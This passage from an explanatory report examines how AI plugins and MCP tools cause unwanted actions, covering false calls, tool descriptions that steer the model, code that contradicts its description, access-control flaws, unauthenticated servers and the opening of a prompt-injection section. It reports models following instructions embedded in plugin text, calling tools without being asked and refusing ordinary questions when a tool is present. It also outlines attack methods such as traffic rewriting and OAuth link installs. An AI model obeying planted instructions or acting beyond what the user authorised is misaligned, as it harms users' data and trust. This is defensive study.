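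- 10,000 requests need the tool, and the model calls it for 9,500 of them. The other 500 are missed calls.
- 990,000 requests do not need the tool, and the model calls it for 990 of them.

The model handled 99.85% of the requests correctly, but 990 of its 10,490 calls, about 9%, were deletions nobody asked for. A developer who looked only at the share of requests handled correctly would think the tool was ready.

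In general, if a share *b* of requests need the tool, and the model calls it for a share *r* of those and a share *e* of the rest, then

unwanted share of calls = (1 − *b*) × *e* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *e*).

The result is very sensitive to *b* and *e*. The next table keeps *r* at 95% and uses more illustrative values for the other two.

| Requests that need the tool (*b*) | False-call rate on the rest (*e*) | Right calls | False calls | Unwanted share |
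|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 95,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 51% |

A rarely needed tool is therefore at greater risk than a popular one with an equally good description. People want to delete an account much less often than they want to check the weather, so a plugin's most dangerous tools often have the lowest *b*.

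Zeng and colleagues' 19.8% is not a suitable value for *e* in this formula, because the benchmark consists of requests chosen to test restraint, while *e* is an average over everything people type. With *b* at 1%, it would imply that about 95% of all calls were unwanted, and users would have noticed. Liu and colleagues' results suggest how that average might arise. If 1% of the 990,000 other requests are near misses, and the model makes a false call on 10% of those and on none of the rest, the total is again 990. Nearly all the danger would then come from the 9,900 requests that resemble real ones, and a developer who tested a delete tool only on unrelated requests, such as questions about the weather, would miss it.

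### When a description affects the rest of the conversation

The host puts every installed tool's description into the same context as the conversation, so a sentence in one tool's description can affect how the model uses other tools. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) describe a clear example of this among the original ChatGPT plugins. They collected the manifests and specifications of 268 plugins from OpenAI's store in June 2023, read them for possible risks and tested the suspicious ones.

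AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, had an instruction in its own description that ChatGPT should always reply in English, which may have been sensible for Amazon listings. ChatGPT normally answered in the language of the question, but when the researchers enabled AMZPRO on July 27, 2023, ChatGPT replied only in English for the rest of the session, even though they did not use the plugin. Because the plugin was never called, nothing unusual would have appeared in a log of its calls.

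Other descriptions led ChatGPT to send plugins requests that users had not meant for them. In its description, Expedia instructed ChatGPT to "ALWAYS" use its plugin for "ANY" travel question, and ChatGPT did so without asking the user, even though Trip.com and Klook were also installed. Lexi Shopper, which recommended Amazon products, had the word "Amazon" in its description, and ChatGPT sent it a request from a user who had asked for no third-party service. Iqbal and colleagues demonstrated each case in a single conversation with a model that is now long out of date, so their results show that these effects occurred, but not how often.

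More recent models can also behave differently when a tool is merely present. Paturi and colleagues asked six models easy questions, and together the models answered 98.2% correctly with no tool available but only 63.5% when the unneeded tool was added. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. It called the tool in fewer than 8% of trials, so false calls cannot explain most of the loss. Without a tool, it correctly answered a question about an anemometer, an instrument for measuring wind speed. With a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information, apparently treating the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could answer. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were hardly affected, so having tools does not inevitably cause this problem.

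OpenAI's guidelines for its public directory require each tool's description to explain when to use the tool and to state any relevant limitations or side effects. The description must not recommend "overly broad triggering" beyond what the user explicitly wants and what the plugin is for. Developers must not use any text that the model reads, including titles and annotations, to manipulate how the model selects or uses other plugins, for example by telling it to prefer one of them. The guidelines also prohibit names such as `best` and `official`.

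Expedia's 2023 instruction and the sentence that worked so well on GPT-4.1 would both break these rules. AMZPRO's instruction is harder to match to a rule because it contained no request for extra calls and no mention of another plugin. The closest is a more general rule that plugins must act only within the task the user has authorised.

A reviewer can spot "ALWAYS" by reading a tool's description, but can find out only by trying the tool on many requests that an ordinary, accurate sentence leads the model to call it for requests that merely resemble the intended ones. The rules also apply only to plugins in the public directory, so someone who installs an unfinished plugin from a personal list or a shared repository gets whatever description the developer had written by that day.

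## When the description and the code disagree

A model can choose the right tool and still cause harm, because it reads the tool's description but never sees the code. Suppose the developer of the to-do manager wants to keep lists short and adds a line to `list_todos` that erases every item older than 90 days, but leaves the description as "Returns the items on the user's to-do list". When a user asks what she has to do this week, the model correctly calls `list_todos` and gives her an accurate answer. The same call erases the passport renewal reminder she wrote in the spring.

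A more capable model would have made the same call, because nothing in the description suggests that a call can erase anything. For the same reason, a model could call the tool five times in one conversation. If the developer has also left `readOnlyHint` set to true, the host may not ask her for confirmation.

### Definition and subtypes

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name and formally define this problem in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They treat a tool *T* as a pair (*D*, *C*), where *D* is all the text about the tool that the model can see and *C* is the code. They compare *D* with *C* on two properties, the tool's functionality (Φ) and its effects on its surroundings (Ψ). For each property, "claim" marks what *D* conveys and "act" marks what *C* does.

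DCI(*T*) = (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

The symbol ⊈ means "is not a subset of". A tool is inconsistent if it does a different job from the one in its description, or if it has any effect that the description does not disclose. The altered `list_todos` meets the second condition because it erases old items and its description discloses no effects.

The formula requires the code's functionality to match the description exactly, but the code may have fewer effects than the description discloses. For example, warning that a tool may delete files when it never does is not an inconsistency under the second test. This is sensible because an unnecessary warning usually harms the user less than a missing one.

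Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them with a tool for searching files. The tool's description is "Search local files by name" unless the table gives a different one.

| Group | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched functionality | Undeclared functionality | The code also searches cloud storage. |
| Mismatched functionality | Overclaimed functionality | The description offers local and cloud search, but the code searches only local files. |
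| Mismatched functionality | Misclaimed functionality | The code deletes the file instead of finding it. |
| Mismatched functionality | Ambiguous functionality | The description is only "Process local files". |
| Undeclared side effects | Resource overconsumption | The code first builds an index of the whole disk. |
| Undeclared side effects | State mutation | The code first changes the folder's permissions so that anyone can alter it. |
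| Undeclared side effects | Data leakage | The code also uploads the search terms to another server. |

### Undeclared changes of state

With state mutation, a tool that appears only to read can also write. In the file-search example, the search returns the right names but also gives every account on the computer permission to alter the folder. The result contains only the names, so the model cannot warn the user, who will find out only if she checks the permissions.

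An undeclared change can also accompany one that the user asked for. One real tool in the study saves generated server code to a file, as described, but without the user's agreement it also changes the file's permissions so the computer can run it as a program.

Some undeclared changes hardly matter. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks up a user's profile. In one version the code also records when someone last looked at the profile, and in another it deletes the profile. The formula treats both as inconsistent, although few people would want a warning about the timestamp. Shi and colleagues' detector takes some account of importance, because one of its prompts has a model judge whether a discrepancy is significant or "a trivial nitpick". Their counts therefore depend partly on the model's judgment of which changes matter.

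Many descriptions give no information about effects. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classified 1,856 MCP tools and found that 65.19% had descriptions of their basic function only, while 7.00% had descriptions that included security information. A short description may still be consistent with the code, since the tool may have no effects to disclose. But the model cannot distinguish such a tool from one whose developer left its effects out of the description.

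Annotations could fill the gap if they were reliable, but some are false. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found destructive tools whose developers had labelled them non-destructive or read-only. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) counted the annotations on 98,291 tools but did not call the tools, so it cannot show how many annotations are true.

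### How the detector compares text with code

Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, a program that reads a tool's description and code without running the tool. It first collects the function that runs when the tool is called, the project's own helper functions up to three steps away, and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over the network or deleting a file. It then gives a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this code, the description, and a list of the seven subtypes.

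Models tend to go along with whatever a question seems to presuppose, so DCIChecker prompts the model twice, once to judge whether the description and code are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If both prompts produce the same label, including the same subtype, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, it gives the model the code, the description and both lines of reasoning in a third prompt to settle the disagreement.

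To test this, the researchers checked 400 real tools by hand. In the next table, precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the detector flagged.

| Prompts used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency prompt only | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Inconsistency prompt only | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Both, with a third to settle disagreements | 96.00% | 97.46% |

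The model missed more than half of the real problems when the prompt asked only about consistency. When asked only about inconsistency, it found them all, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms. The two prompts disagreed on 153 of the 400 tools, which left many cases for the third prompt.

The recall of 97.46% is probably too high for the whole collection. Shi and colleagues measured it on 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, but in the whole collection it passes about eight tools for every one it flags. Five of the 200 passed tools were inconsistent. If the same share of all 15,123 passed tools is inconsistent, DCIChecker missed about 380, and its recall over the collection is nearer 83%. That estimate is imprecise because it is based on only five misses, which are consistent with a recall anywhere from about 68% to 94%. The precision figure does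 not have this problem.

Ordinary security scanners miss most inconsistencies between description and code. Of the 197 confirmed in the sample, DCIChecker found 192, the agent security scanner Agent Scan found 50, and Semgrep, which scans code for security flaws, found 5. The comparison favours DCIChecker because its own verdicts determined the sample, but the gap is wide. The other two scanners look for different faults, so a clean result from them is not evidence that a description is accurate.

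DCIChecker can miss false descriptions of plugins because it checks the plugin's code, while the operation itself often runs on someone else's servers, behind the API the plugin wraps. For example, Railway's dashboard offered an undo period that its old `volumeDelete` API call did not. If a plugin for `volumeDelete` had promised that undo period, its description would have been false, but its code would have contained only a request to Railway and nothing that contradicted the description.

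### How common inconsistencies are

Shi and colleagues applied DCIChecker to 2,214 MCP servers written in Python, which earlier researchers had gathered from several public marketplaces. These servers offered 19,200 tools.

| Finding | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools with no description | 2,170 | 19,200 extracted tools | 11.30% |
| Inconsistent tools | 1,907 | 19,200 extracted tools | 9.93% |
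| Inconsistent tools | 1,907 | 17,030 tools with usable descriptions | 11.20% |
| Servers with at least one inconsistent tool | 775 | 2,214 servers | 35.00% |

The 11.20% figure is the better estimate of how often a description disagrees with the code, because the 9.93% figure also counts tools that have no description. Adjusting for the false alarms and misses in the hand-checked sample would raise that estimate to about 13%.

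Developers may not know that they have published a tool without a description. The Python software kit for MCP can take the description from the docstring, a comment at the top of a function. If the developer omits that comment, the model gets only the tool's name and inputs.

Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of the 1,907 cases, or about 470 tools. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers counted each tool only under its main subtype. Some tools in the most common subtype, overclaimed functionality (35.40%), also make undisclosed changes.

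About 60% of the inconsistent tools (1,150) come from just 183 servers, each of which has three or more. Someone who installs a few carefully written servers may never encounter an inconsistent tool, but a single carelessly written server may add several at once.

These figures don't measure how often inconsistent tools have harmed anyone. The study counts each tool once, so a tool in an abandoned project counts as much as one with thousands of users. The researchers did not run the tools against live services or track what happened to their users. They also studied only servers written in Python, which make up about 40% of working MCP servers.

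There is some evidence that the worst mismatches are more common in little-used servers. Li, Ma and colleagues compared the code of 10,240 servers with their documentation and found that 1,393 matched poorly. In the worst group, less than 40% of what the code did agreed with the documentation. That group included 3.5% of servers with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, and 1% of those with a hundred or more.

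This study, however, compared the code with files that people read, such as the README, rather than with the text that the model sees. For instance, the documentation for `longport-mcp`, a server for a trading service, omits the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`, so a trade might surprise someone who had read only the documentation. But if the server offers those functions as tools, the model would at least see their names.

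### The order that needs no approval

One of Shi and colleagues' real cases is a tool that submits orders to an exchange called MAX. According to its description, a confirmation prompt "requires explicit user approval before execution". The code has no such prompt and sends the order straight to the exchange.

A description that falsely promises an approval prompt before every order is worse than one that does not mention approval, because it makes unwanted trades more likely. If the prompt did appear, the user could cancel a mistaken order, so the model could reasonably call the tool while still unsure what the user wanted. For example, if the user writes, "I'm thinking of buying some more at this price," the model might call the tool so that the user can review the order in the promised prompt. The order would then go through without review.

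The host might still prompt the user for confirmation before it sends the call. Yao and colleagues report that some server developers expect hosts to do this for destructive tools. But developers do not control which host people use, and many hosts do not prompt for confirmation.

Even a genuine approval step may work in one host and fail in another. MCP lets a server ask the user a question, a feature called elicitation, but the host has to display the question. In a sample of 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask the user by default before a destructive action. Of these, 130 can still run without the user's answer if the host cannot display the question. The researchers also estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own.

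The exchange Kraken's MCP server asks for approval before every order, withdrawal or transfer, but Kraken discloses in its documentation that users get no prompt from the server if their host cannot display one. A developer who reads this can choose a host that can display the prompt. The warning will reach the model only if it also appears in the tool description.

### The "safe" salary database

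Another real tool has the description "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database". SQL is a language for reading and changing databases. The tool's code runs whatever SQL the model writes, without checking it, and then commits any changes, which makes them permanent.

Suppose a manager asks what the payroll would be if everyone in sales got a 3% raise. The model could calculate the total without changing the database. It could also raise the salaries in the database, add them up and change them back, which might seem acceptable if "safely" meant that the tool would discard any changes. If something interrupts the model before it changes them back, the raises stay in the company's records.

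The word "safely" may have an innocent origin. Glama's *query_data* lists a similar public tool, whose description also begins "Execute SQL queries safely" and whose code also runs any SQL and commits the changes. That code includes error handling, so the developer may have meant only that a faulty query would not crash the server. Nothing available to a model shows which kind of safety the developer meant.

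The developer of the salary tool could fix the inconsistency by changing either the code or the description. Restricting the code to read-only queries would make the existing description true. Rewriting the description to say that the tool runs any SQL and saves the changes could help the model use the tool more carefully, but the tool could still overwrite every salary.

### Deception and ordinary mistakes

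Comparing a description with the code does not show why they differ, and Shi and colleagues do not accuse any developer of bad intent. But some developers do deceive people. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that `postmark-mcp`, a package for sending email through an AI assistant, was secretly copying every message to its developer's server. The developer had copied a legitimate library from the email company Postmark and, according to The Hacker News (2025), added the malicious code in version 1.0.16.

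A model using this package could choose the right tool, write the right message and address it correctly, and the developer would still get a copy. According to Koi, the package was downloaded 1,500 times a week. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) gives an estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, but this depends on assumptions about how many organisations used the package and how much email each sent.

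Searching for suspicious wording would not reliably catch this kind of deception, because the description can be ordinary. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found only 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions, but they were looking for text that could mislead a model, not for every mismatch between description and code. A check also applies only to the version checked. Anyone who compared an earlier version of `postmark-mcp` with its description would not have found the code that copied the emails.

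Other inconsistencies look more like carelessness. In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, the description offers local weather forecasts but the code looks up exchange rates. No one obviously gains from that, so the developer probably copied a template and forgot to change the text. Inconsistent tools on the same server also tend to have the same subtype of inconsistency, which the researchers suggest may come from shared templates and writing habits.

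Descriptions can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues describe a common "Code-First, Description-Last" way of working, in which developers build the tool and treat its description as an afterthought. If they later change what the tool does, they may not think to update the description, because it doesn't affect whether the code runs. The 90-day clean-up in `list_todos` could easily happen this way, since the developer would see the right list on the screen and have no reason to reopen the description.

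Shi and colleagues suggest that many overclaimed descriptions cover features that developers planned but had not built. The to-do manager's developer might plan a bin for deleted items and write "Deleted items can be restored for 30 days" before building it. The sentence may be true by the release date. Until then, the description gives the model good reason to treat `delete_todo` as reversible, and anyone who gets the plugin early can lose items permanently.

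## How unreleased plugins become reachable

On March 24, 2023, the day after OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins, a security researcher known as rez0 removed one parameter from a request, and ChatGPT's server returned a list of more than 80 plugins that OpenAI had not released. People can also reach unfinished plugins in other ways, some of which are more dangerous.

### The March 2023 exposure

When a user opened ChatGPT's plugin store, the web page requested the catalogue from OpenAI's servers, which returned a record for each plugin. A parameter is a setting sent with such a request, for example the maximum number of records to return.

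In his announcement, rez0 did not name the parameter he had removed. It may have been `statuses=approved`, which appears at the end of a catalogue request for up to 250 plugins that a developer copied into the forum thread *Using a ChatGPT Plugin to Discover Other Plugins*. If a server treats that setting as an optional filter, a request without it will return plugins of every status. Nobody in the thread connects the setting with rez0's discovery, so this is only a plausible guess.

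Each record in *plugins.json*, a copy of the catalogue that someone saved on GitHub in 2023, gives the plugin's review status, its whole manifest, and whether the user has installed it and logged in to it. The manifest includes `description_for_model`, so anyone who obtained an unreleased plugin's record could read the instructions its developer had written for the model. According to City Magazine, Speak, a language-teaching service, instructed ChatGPT to use a request named `explainTask` when a question was ambiguous.

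rez0 mentioned a "DAN plugin", apparently named after a popular prompt for getting round ChatGPT's rules, and a "Crypto Prices Plugin". City Magazine's account of the list also includes Klarna, Expedia, Slack, OpenTable and Instacart, which OpenAI had named as partners the day before. If that is right, some of the 80 were no secret, although their plugins may still have been unfinished.

The blog post *ChatGPT Plug-ins* (2023) reproduces rez0's first account, in which he wrote that people could also use the unreleased plugins because OpenAI checked their permission only on the client side, in the user's own browser. He sent the browser's traffic through an HTTP proxy, a program that can rewrite messages between browser and server. A match-and-replace rule makes the proxy change a chosen piece of text whenever it appears. In an invented example, the server labels a plugin "unapproved", the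 proxy changes the word to "approved", and the page shows an install button it would otherwise hide.

Later the same day, rez0 corrected this. The server had returned the unreviewed plugins, and only the installation step had shown client-side behaviour. OpenAI fixed the fault within hours, but rez0's original account kept circulating. *ChatGPT Plug-ins*, from April 4, quotes it without the correction, next to a Hacker News commenter's complaint about "implementing security checks purely client side".

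According to the corrected account, the server gave out records that it should have withheld, and the web page enforced at least part of the restriction on installing. If every check had been in the browser, anyone could have listed, installed and called any plugin, but the corrected account doesn't establish that. It leaves unknown what OpenAI's servers would have done at later steps, such as when ChatGPT tried to send a call to an unreviewed plugin.

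### Hiding a function instead of refusing it

Programmers often mistake hiding a function for blocking access to it. If a web page has no button for listing unreviewed plugins, ordinary users won't list them, but anyone can use other software to send the request that such a button would send.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes this fault in its 2023 list of the ten main API risks. Entry API5, "broken function level authorization", covers servers that fail to check whether a caller is in the group allowed to use a function. Presumably only OpenAI's staff and testers were meant to list unreviewed plugins, so rez0's request fits this description well.

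The developer of the to-do manager could make the same mistake. Suppose she decides that `delete_todo` isn't ready and leaves it out of the plugin's specification. This hides the tool from the model and prevents most false calls. But the wrapped API still accepts deletion requests because her own app needs them. Unless the service checks who sent a request, a stranger who works out the right address can delete items.

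Entry API9, "improper inventory management", concerns versions of an API that their owner has forgotten or never recorded. In OWASP's example, a social network limits how often anyone can guess a password-reset code. A researcher finds a test version of the API at another address that lacks this limit, and can use it to reset any user's password. A plugin's developer could easily leave a similar copy behind. Before release, she might run a test server that requires no login but uses real to-do lists, then move the finished plugin to a new address and leave the old server running.

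A host can also retire a plugin format without affecting the servers behind it. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2024) looked for 1,038 former plugins after OpenAI had closed the plugin store. It found that 417 were still available as GPTs, and that the APIs of 41 still answered requests from outside ChatGPT.

### What each kind of access allows

People may be able to see a plugin but not install it, or install it but not complete a call. The table shows what each kind of access allows and whom it could harm.

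| Access | What a person can do | Who can refuse it | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the plugin | Read its name and manifest | The host | The plugin's maker |
| Installing it | Add it to an account, so that the model can see its tools | The host | The account's owner, once the model uses it |
| Calling it through the host | Have the model use its tools | The host or the service | The account's owner, and anyone who shares the data or receives a message |
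| Calling the wrapped API directly | Send requests without the host or the model | The service only | The service's maker and potentially all its users |

Unlike the rest, direct calls don't depend on a model's mistake. The caller chooses the operation and its inputs, so better tool descriptions and the host's warnings offer no protection. The caller also doesn't need to have seen or installed the plugin in ChatGPT. The API's address is enough, and a 2023 manifest pointed to the file that contained it.

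### Plugin APIs that answered outsiders

Yan and colleagues tested how many ChatGPT plugins would accept direct requests. OpenAI required each developer to put the manifest at a standard path on the API's own domain, so the researchers took the web address of each plugin's legal document, replaced the end with that path, and found 368 manifests. They used the manifests to look up each plugin's requests, then built examples and sent them from three IP addresses at different times. They ignored replies without useful content, since a server may report success but return only "Service Unavailable".

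| Result | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Returned data, no login required | 141 |
| Returned data although the plugin required a login | 24 |
| Returned data when the request included a token from the manifest | 8 |
| Refused for lack of authorization | 55 |
| Returned another error, such as "access prohibited" or "not found" | 62 |
| Refused because of too many requests | 42 |

In all, 173 plugins returned data. That is 52.1% of the 332 tested plugins in the table, the figure Yan and colleagues report, and 16.7% of the 1,038 they collected. Neither figure is a good estimate for the whole store. Developers who hid their manifests may also have protected their APIs better, so the untested plugins were probably less open than the tested ones. But the 42 servers that refused because of too many requests might have answered if the requests had been sent more slowly. If all of them had, the share among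 tested plugins would rise to about 65%.

An API can reasonably answer requests from anyone if, like a weather service, it gives everyone the same information. Many of the 141 plugins that required no login may have been of this kind. The other 32 are more worrying because their developers had intended some protection. Eight of them relied on a token that anyone could read in the manifest. *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* (Ren, 2025) found that these tokens did not change, so anyone who copied one could keep using it. Ren also co-wrote the earlier study and used much of the same data, so the thesis adds detail but is not independent confirmation.

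Both studies show that many servers did not check where a request came from. However, they do not separate requests that read data from requests that change it, or public data from private, so they do not show how many servers would have let a stranger delete something.

When Yan and colleagues reported the problems, OpenAI's security team acknowledged them but said fixing them was outside its scope. The researchers did not contact the developers individually, and they do not know whether OpenAI did. When they repeated the tests on April 9, 2024, the plugin store's last day, the number of plugins that returned data had fallen from 173 to 111. Some developers had presumably added checks, but others may have shut down their servers as the store closed.

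OpenAI's answer is partly reasonable, because it could not add a login check to another company's server. But it decided which plugins to list, and could have sent each API a test request from outside ChatGPT before approving the plugin.

### Installing a plugin by clicking a link

Some flaws let an attacker install a plugin on another person's account. In March 2024 the security company Salt Labs published three sets of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins, one of which affected how ChatGPT itself installed plugins.

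It involved OAuth, a common way to give one program access to an account at another service without sharing the password. Normally the user chooses a plugin, and the host sends her browser to the plugin's login page, where she approves the connection. The login service then sends her browser back to an OpenAI address with a one-time code in the link, and the host uses the code to complete the installation.

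According to SC Magazine, an attacker could create a plugin whose login service ran on a domain he controlled, which let him obtain a return link with a valid code. If he sent the link to another user and she clicked it while logged in to ChatGPT, ChatGPT installed his plugin on her account without asking for confirmation. The plugin could then collect sensitive information from her conversations.

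The flaw worked because ChatGPT let people complete an installation they had never started. A host can prevent this by generating a random value when the user starts an installation, storing it in the browser session and checking it when the user returns. A victim who clicks on an attacker's link has no matching value in their session, so the installation fails.

The other two vulnerabilities concerned plugins that people had chosen to install. AskTheCode, a plugin built with the PluginLab.AI service, answered questions about a user's code on GitHub. *Researchers found multiple flaws in ChatGPT plugins*, from Security Affairs, quotes Salt Labs as saying that attackers could access any AskTheCode user's GitHub repositories by taking over an account on the plugin. The attack did not require the victim to click on anything. The third flaw affected several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI,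 that did not check where a login token would be sent, so a crafted link could send it to an attacker. TechTarget notes that this kind of attack is much older than ChatGPT.

OpenAI and the plugin developers fixed the flaws, according to OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in ChatGPT Plugins Exposed User Data and Accounts* (2024). The installation flaw Salt Labs reported involved an attacker's own plugin, unlike the one rez0 reported, which involved a partner's unfinished plugin. But it means that a plugin's presence on an account doesn't prove the owner decided to install it.

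### Whether the 2023 exposure was dangerous

The argument against treating rez0's finding as serious is that it mainly revealed catalogue text. Reading a plugin's record changes nothing in anyone's account, and OpenAI sent the same kind of text to users' browsers once a plugin was released. *Understanding ChatGPT prompt engineering through plug-ins manifests* reports copying the records of all 127 plugins in the store in May 2023, after the fix, using the browser's ordinary developer panel. Half of the descriptions written for the model were about 280 characters or shorter, and the shortest had 16. Seeing such text early could embarrass a company whose partnership was still secret. It could also help someone build an imitation plugin, a risk that Yan and colleagues raise, but a released plugin's manifest would help just as much.

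To go beyond reading, a person had to deliberately install the plugin on her own account by rewriting her browser's traffic. Someone able to do that would probably have known the plugin was unfinished. Any data the plugin deleted would usually have been her own.

The case for concern is that these plugins could act on other services. At the launch, OpenAI described plugins as able to book flights and order food, and Ren later found plugins whose login settings specified read and write access, or full access to a service. Nobody had finished reviewing the unreleased plugins' instructions or their APIs. Installing one would also have put other people at risk. A mistaken Slack message goes to colleagues, and a to-do service that can't distinguish between callers, like the one in OpenAI's example manifest, might delete a stranger's items. Once one person has worked out how to rewrite the traffic,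 others can copy the rule without understanding it.

The lack of review matters less if the review process was poor, and there is some evidence that it was. A participant in the forum thread about discovering plugins noticed that an approved chess plugin listed `example.com`, the placeholder in OpenAI's sample manifest, as the address of its legal information. The plugin's developer called it an oversight, and another participant replied that a few plugins had done the same, including Expedia's.

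A more serious lapse concerned write tools. OpenAI's store rules said it would reject plugins that took actions without asking the user to confirm them. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reported that OpenAI did not seem to be enforcing this rule when the store had 445 approved plugins. One of them, Chat with Code, created an issue (a public or shared note about a problem) on a user's GitHub project during a conversation, apparently by accident. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* says that after the case attracted attention online, OpenAI withdrew the plugin because it did not ask for confirmation.

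Released plugins had similar faults, which weakens the argument that unreleased ones were especially dangerous. But those faults also support the argument that an early plugin could make unwanted changes. If an approved plugin could accidentally write to GitHub, unreviewed versions presumably could too.

None of this is evidence that the March 2023 exposure harmed anyone. rez0 reported a fault in access control, but no lost data, mistaken messages or unwanted purchases. The fault lasted only hours after he made it public, though it may have existed unnoticed for longer. OpenAI had also opened plugins to only a small group of users. Showing harm would require a record of a call to an unreleased plugin and of an unwanted change that resulted from it. Without such a record, the most reasonable view is that OpenAI made a serious mistake in its access checks but the consequences were probably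 minor.

### Developer mode

People no longer need to alter their browser's traffic to use an unreviewed plugin in ChatGPT. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced developer mode, which lets users connect an MCP server by entering its address. ChatGPT can then use the server's write tools as well as its read tools. OpenAI's documentation warned that the model might make mistakes with write tools and destroy data.

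Developer mode gives developers the early access they need for testing. It is safer than the 2023 loophole in some ways, because the user has to switch it on and gets a warning, and ChatGPT by default asks for confirmation before a write. It is still risky because it works on ordinary accounts. A developer who connects the to-do manager to her real list instead of a test list can lose real items. People who aren't developers can also switch it on by following instructions from a stranger who wants them to install something.

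Installing one plugin can connect more than one untested service. OpenAI says some plugins now include several apps, each linking an external account with its own information and actions. Someone trying the to-do manager's new calendar feature might therefore also get an unfinished email tool.

### Changes after approval

A tool can also reach users untested if it is added after the plugin was approved. Ren compares ChatGPT plugins with browser extensions. The developer of a Chrome or Firefox extension uploads the complete code to the store, but a ChatGPT plugin runs on its developer's own server, so she can change it at any time. In effect, the reviewer approves only the plugin's address and its behaviour at the time of review.

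The same is true of remote MCP servers. Suppose a user approves the to-do manager while it offers only `list_todos` and `add_todo`. A month later the developer adds `delete_todo`, and the server includes it the next time the host requests its list of tools. If the host accepts the new list automatically, the model can delete items for a user who never agreed to a delete tool. The host can protect the user from the addition by keeping the old list until someone approves the new one. But comparing the lists won't reveal a change in the code behind a tool whose name and description stay the same, such as the line in `postmark-mcp` that copied emails.

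There is a little evidence of such drift in the 2023 store. Yan and colleagues compared what the store showed users with the manifests on the developers' servers, and found 34 plugins with different names and 8 with different descriptions. They suggest that some developers had failed to update one copy and that others may have meant to deceive. Their method counted only substantial differences in wording, so the totals exclude smaller edits, such as a deleted "only".

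Some hosts have also tied approval to a plugin's name rather than to the command it runs. In 2025 the security company Check Point found that the coding tool Cursor asked users to approve an MCP server once, then trusted any entry with that name in the settings file. Anyone who could edit a shared project's settings could replace the command under that name, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. Cursor's makers changed the tool to require new approval after any edit.

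The host has little control over what the developer's server does with a call. OpenAI tells plugin builders that their server-side code has no network restrictions except those of their own hosting. An approved tool could therefore start contacting another company's service without any change in the request the host sends.

### Generic executors

A generic executor is a tool that takes the name of an operation as input and carries it out. For example, `execute_sql` runs any database command the model writes. A model can use an executor to reach operations that nobody listed as tools.

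Members of OpenAI's forum worked out an early version in 2023. ChatGPT let a user enable only three plugins at a time. To get around this limit, one developer proposed a "Universal Local Plugin" that took a plugin's name, the endpoint to call and any further details. The program ran on the user's computer, looked up the named plugin in the catalogue, sent the request directly to that plugin's server and returned the answer to ChatGPT. The developer reported that it worked, except with plugins that required an OAuth login, had reached a request limit or gave a wrong address.

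ChatGPT counted only one installed plugin. The model specified operations as data in its calls to that plugin, so the three-plugin limit no longer restricted which operations it could request. The developer had expected that a model shown every endpoint might choose the wrong one, and the three inputs made it unnecessary to list them all.

Suppose the to-do manager had a tool called `run_operation`, and its developer mentioned only "list" and "add" in the description. The API might also accept "delete_all", which she had written to clear her test data. A model trying to help a user "start fresh" could guess that name, or find it in an error message that listed the valid operations. No one would have described "delete_all" for the model or tested when the model would use it. It would also share the annotation for `run_operation`, which might understate the danger. OpenAI's rule against general-purpose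 tools keeps tools like this out of its public directory, but doesn't keep them off servers that people connect themselves.

The plugins that required an OAuth login rejected the forum developer's direct requests, whatever software he used to send them.

### MCP servers without authentication

Many MCP servers have been reachable by anyone on the internet. The usually cited figure of 1,862 comes from a scan that the security company Knostic published in July 2025. Its researchers searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for servers whose responses resembled MCP. They checked 119 of the results by hand, and all of them returned their list of tools without requiring proof of identity.

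Knostic confirmed missing authentication only for the 119 servers it checked by hand, although people sometimes cite the finding as covering all 1,862. The other 1,743 may well have been similar, but the hand-checked group was not necessarily a random sample. The check also covered only the listing of tools, and a server can list its tools to anyone while still requiring a login to call them. Strangers could therefore see the tools on the 119 servers, but it is uncertain whether they could have called them.

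The result is also more than a year old, and the number of MCP servers has changed since then. OpenAI's guidance for plugin builders now recommends OAuth 2.1 for connecting external accounts. Following this advice protects the finished plugin, but not a test server that the developer put online for an afternoon and forgot to take down.

An open server is more exposed than an unreleased plugin in a catalogue because a stranger could call `delete_todo` on it without a ChatGPT account, an installed plugin or a model that misunderstood a request. If the server used the developer's login to reach the to-do service, the service would treat the stranger's deletion as the developer's.

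## How planted text can turn a write tool against its user

A stranger who can't reach the to-do manager's server may still be able to cause a harmful call through prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page, an email or a file that the model reads and follows as if it were an instruction. Unlike a vague tool description, which causes wrong calls by accident, planted text is deliberate, and the attacker can revise it until it works.

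### From outside text to a tool call

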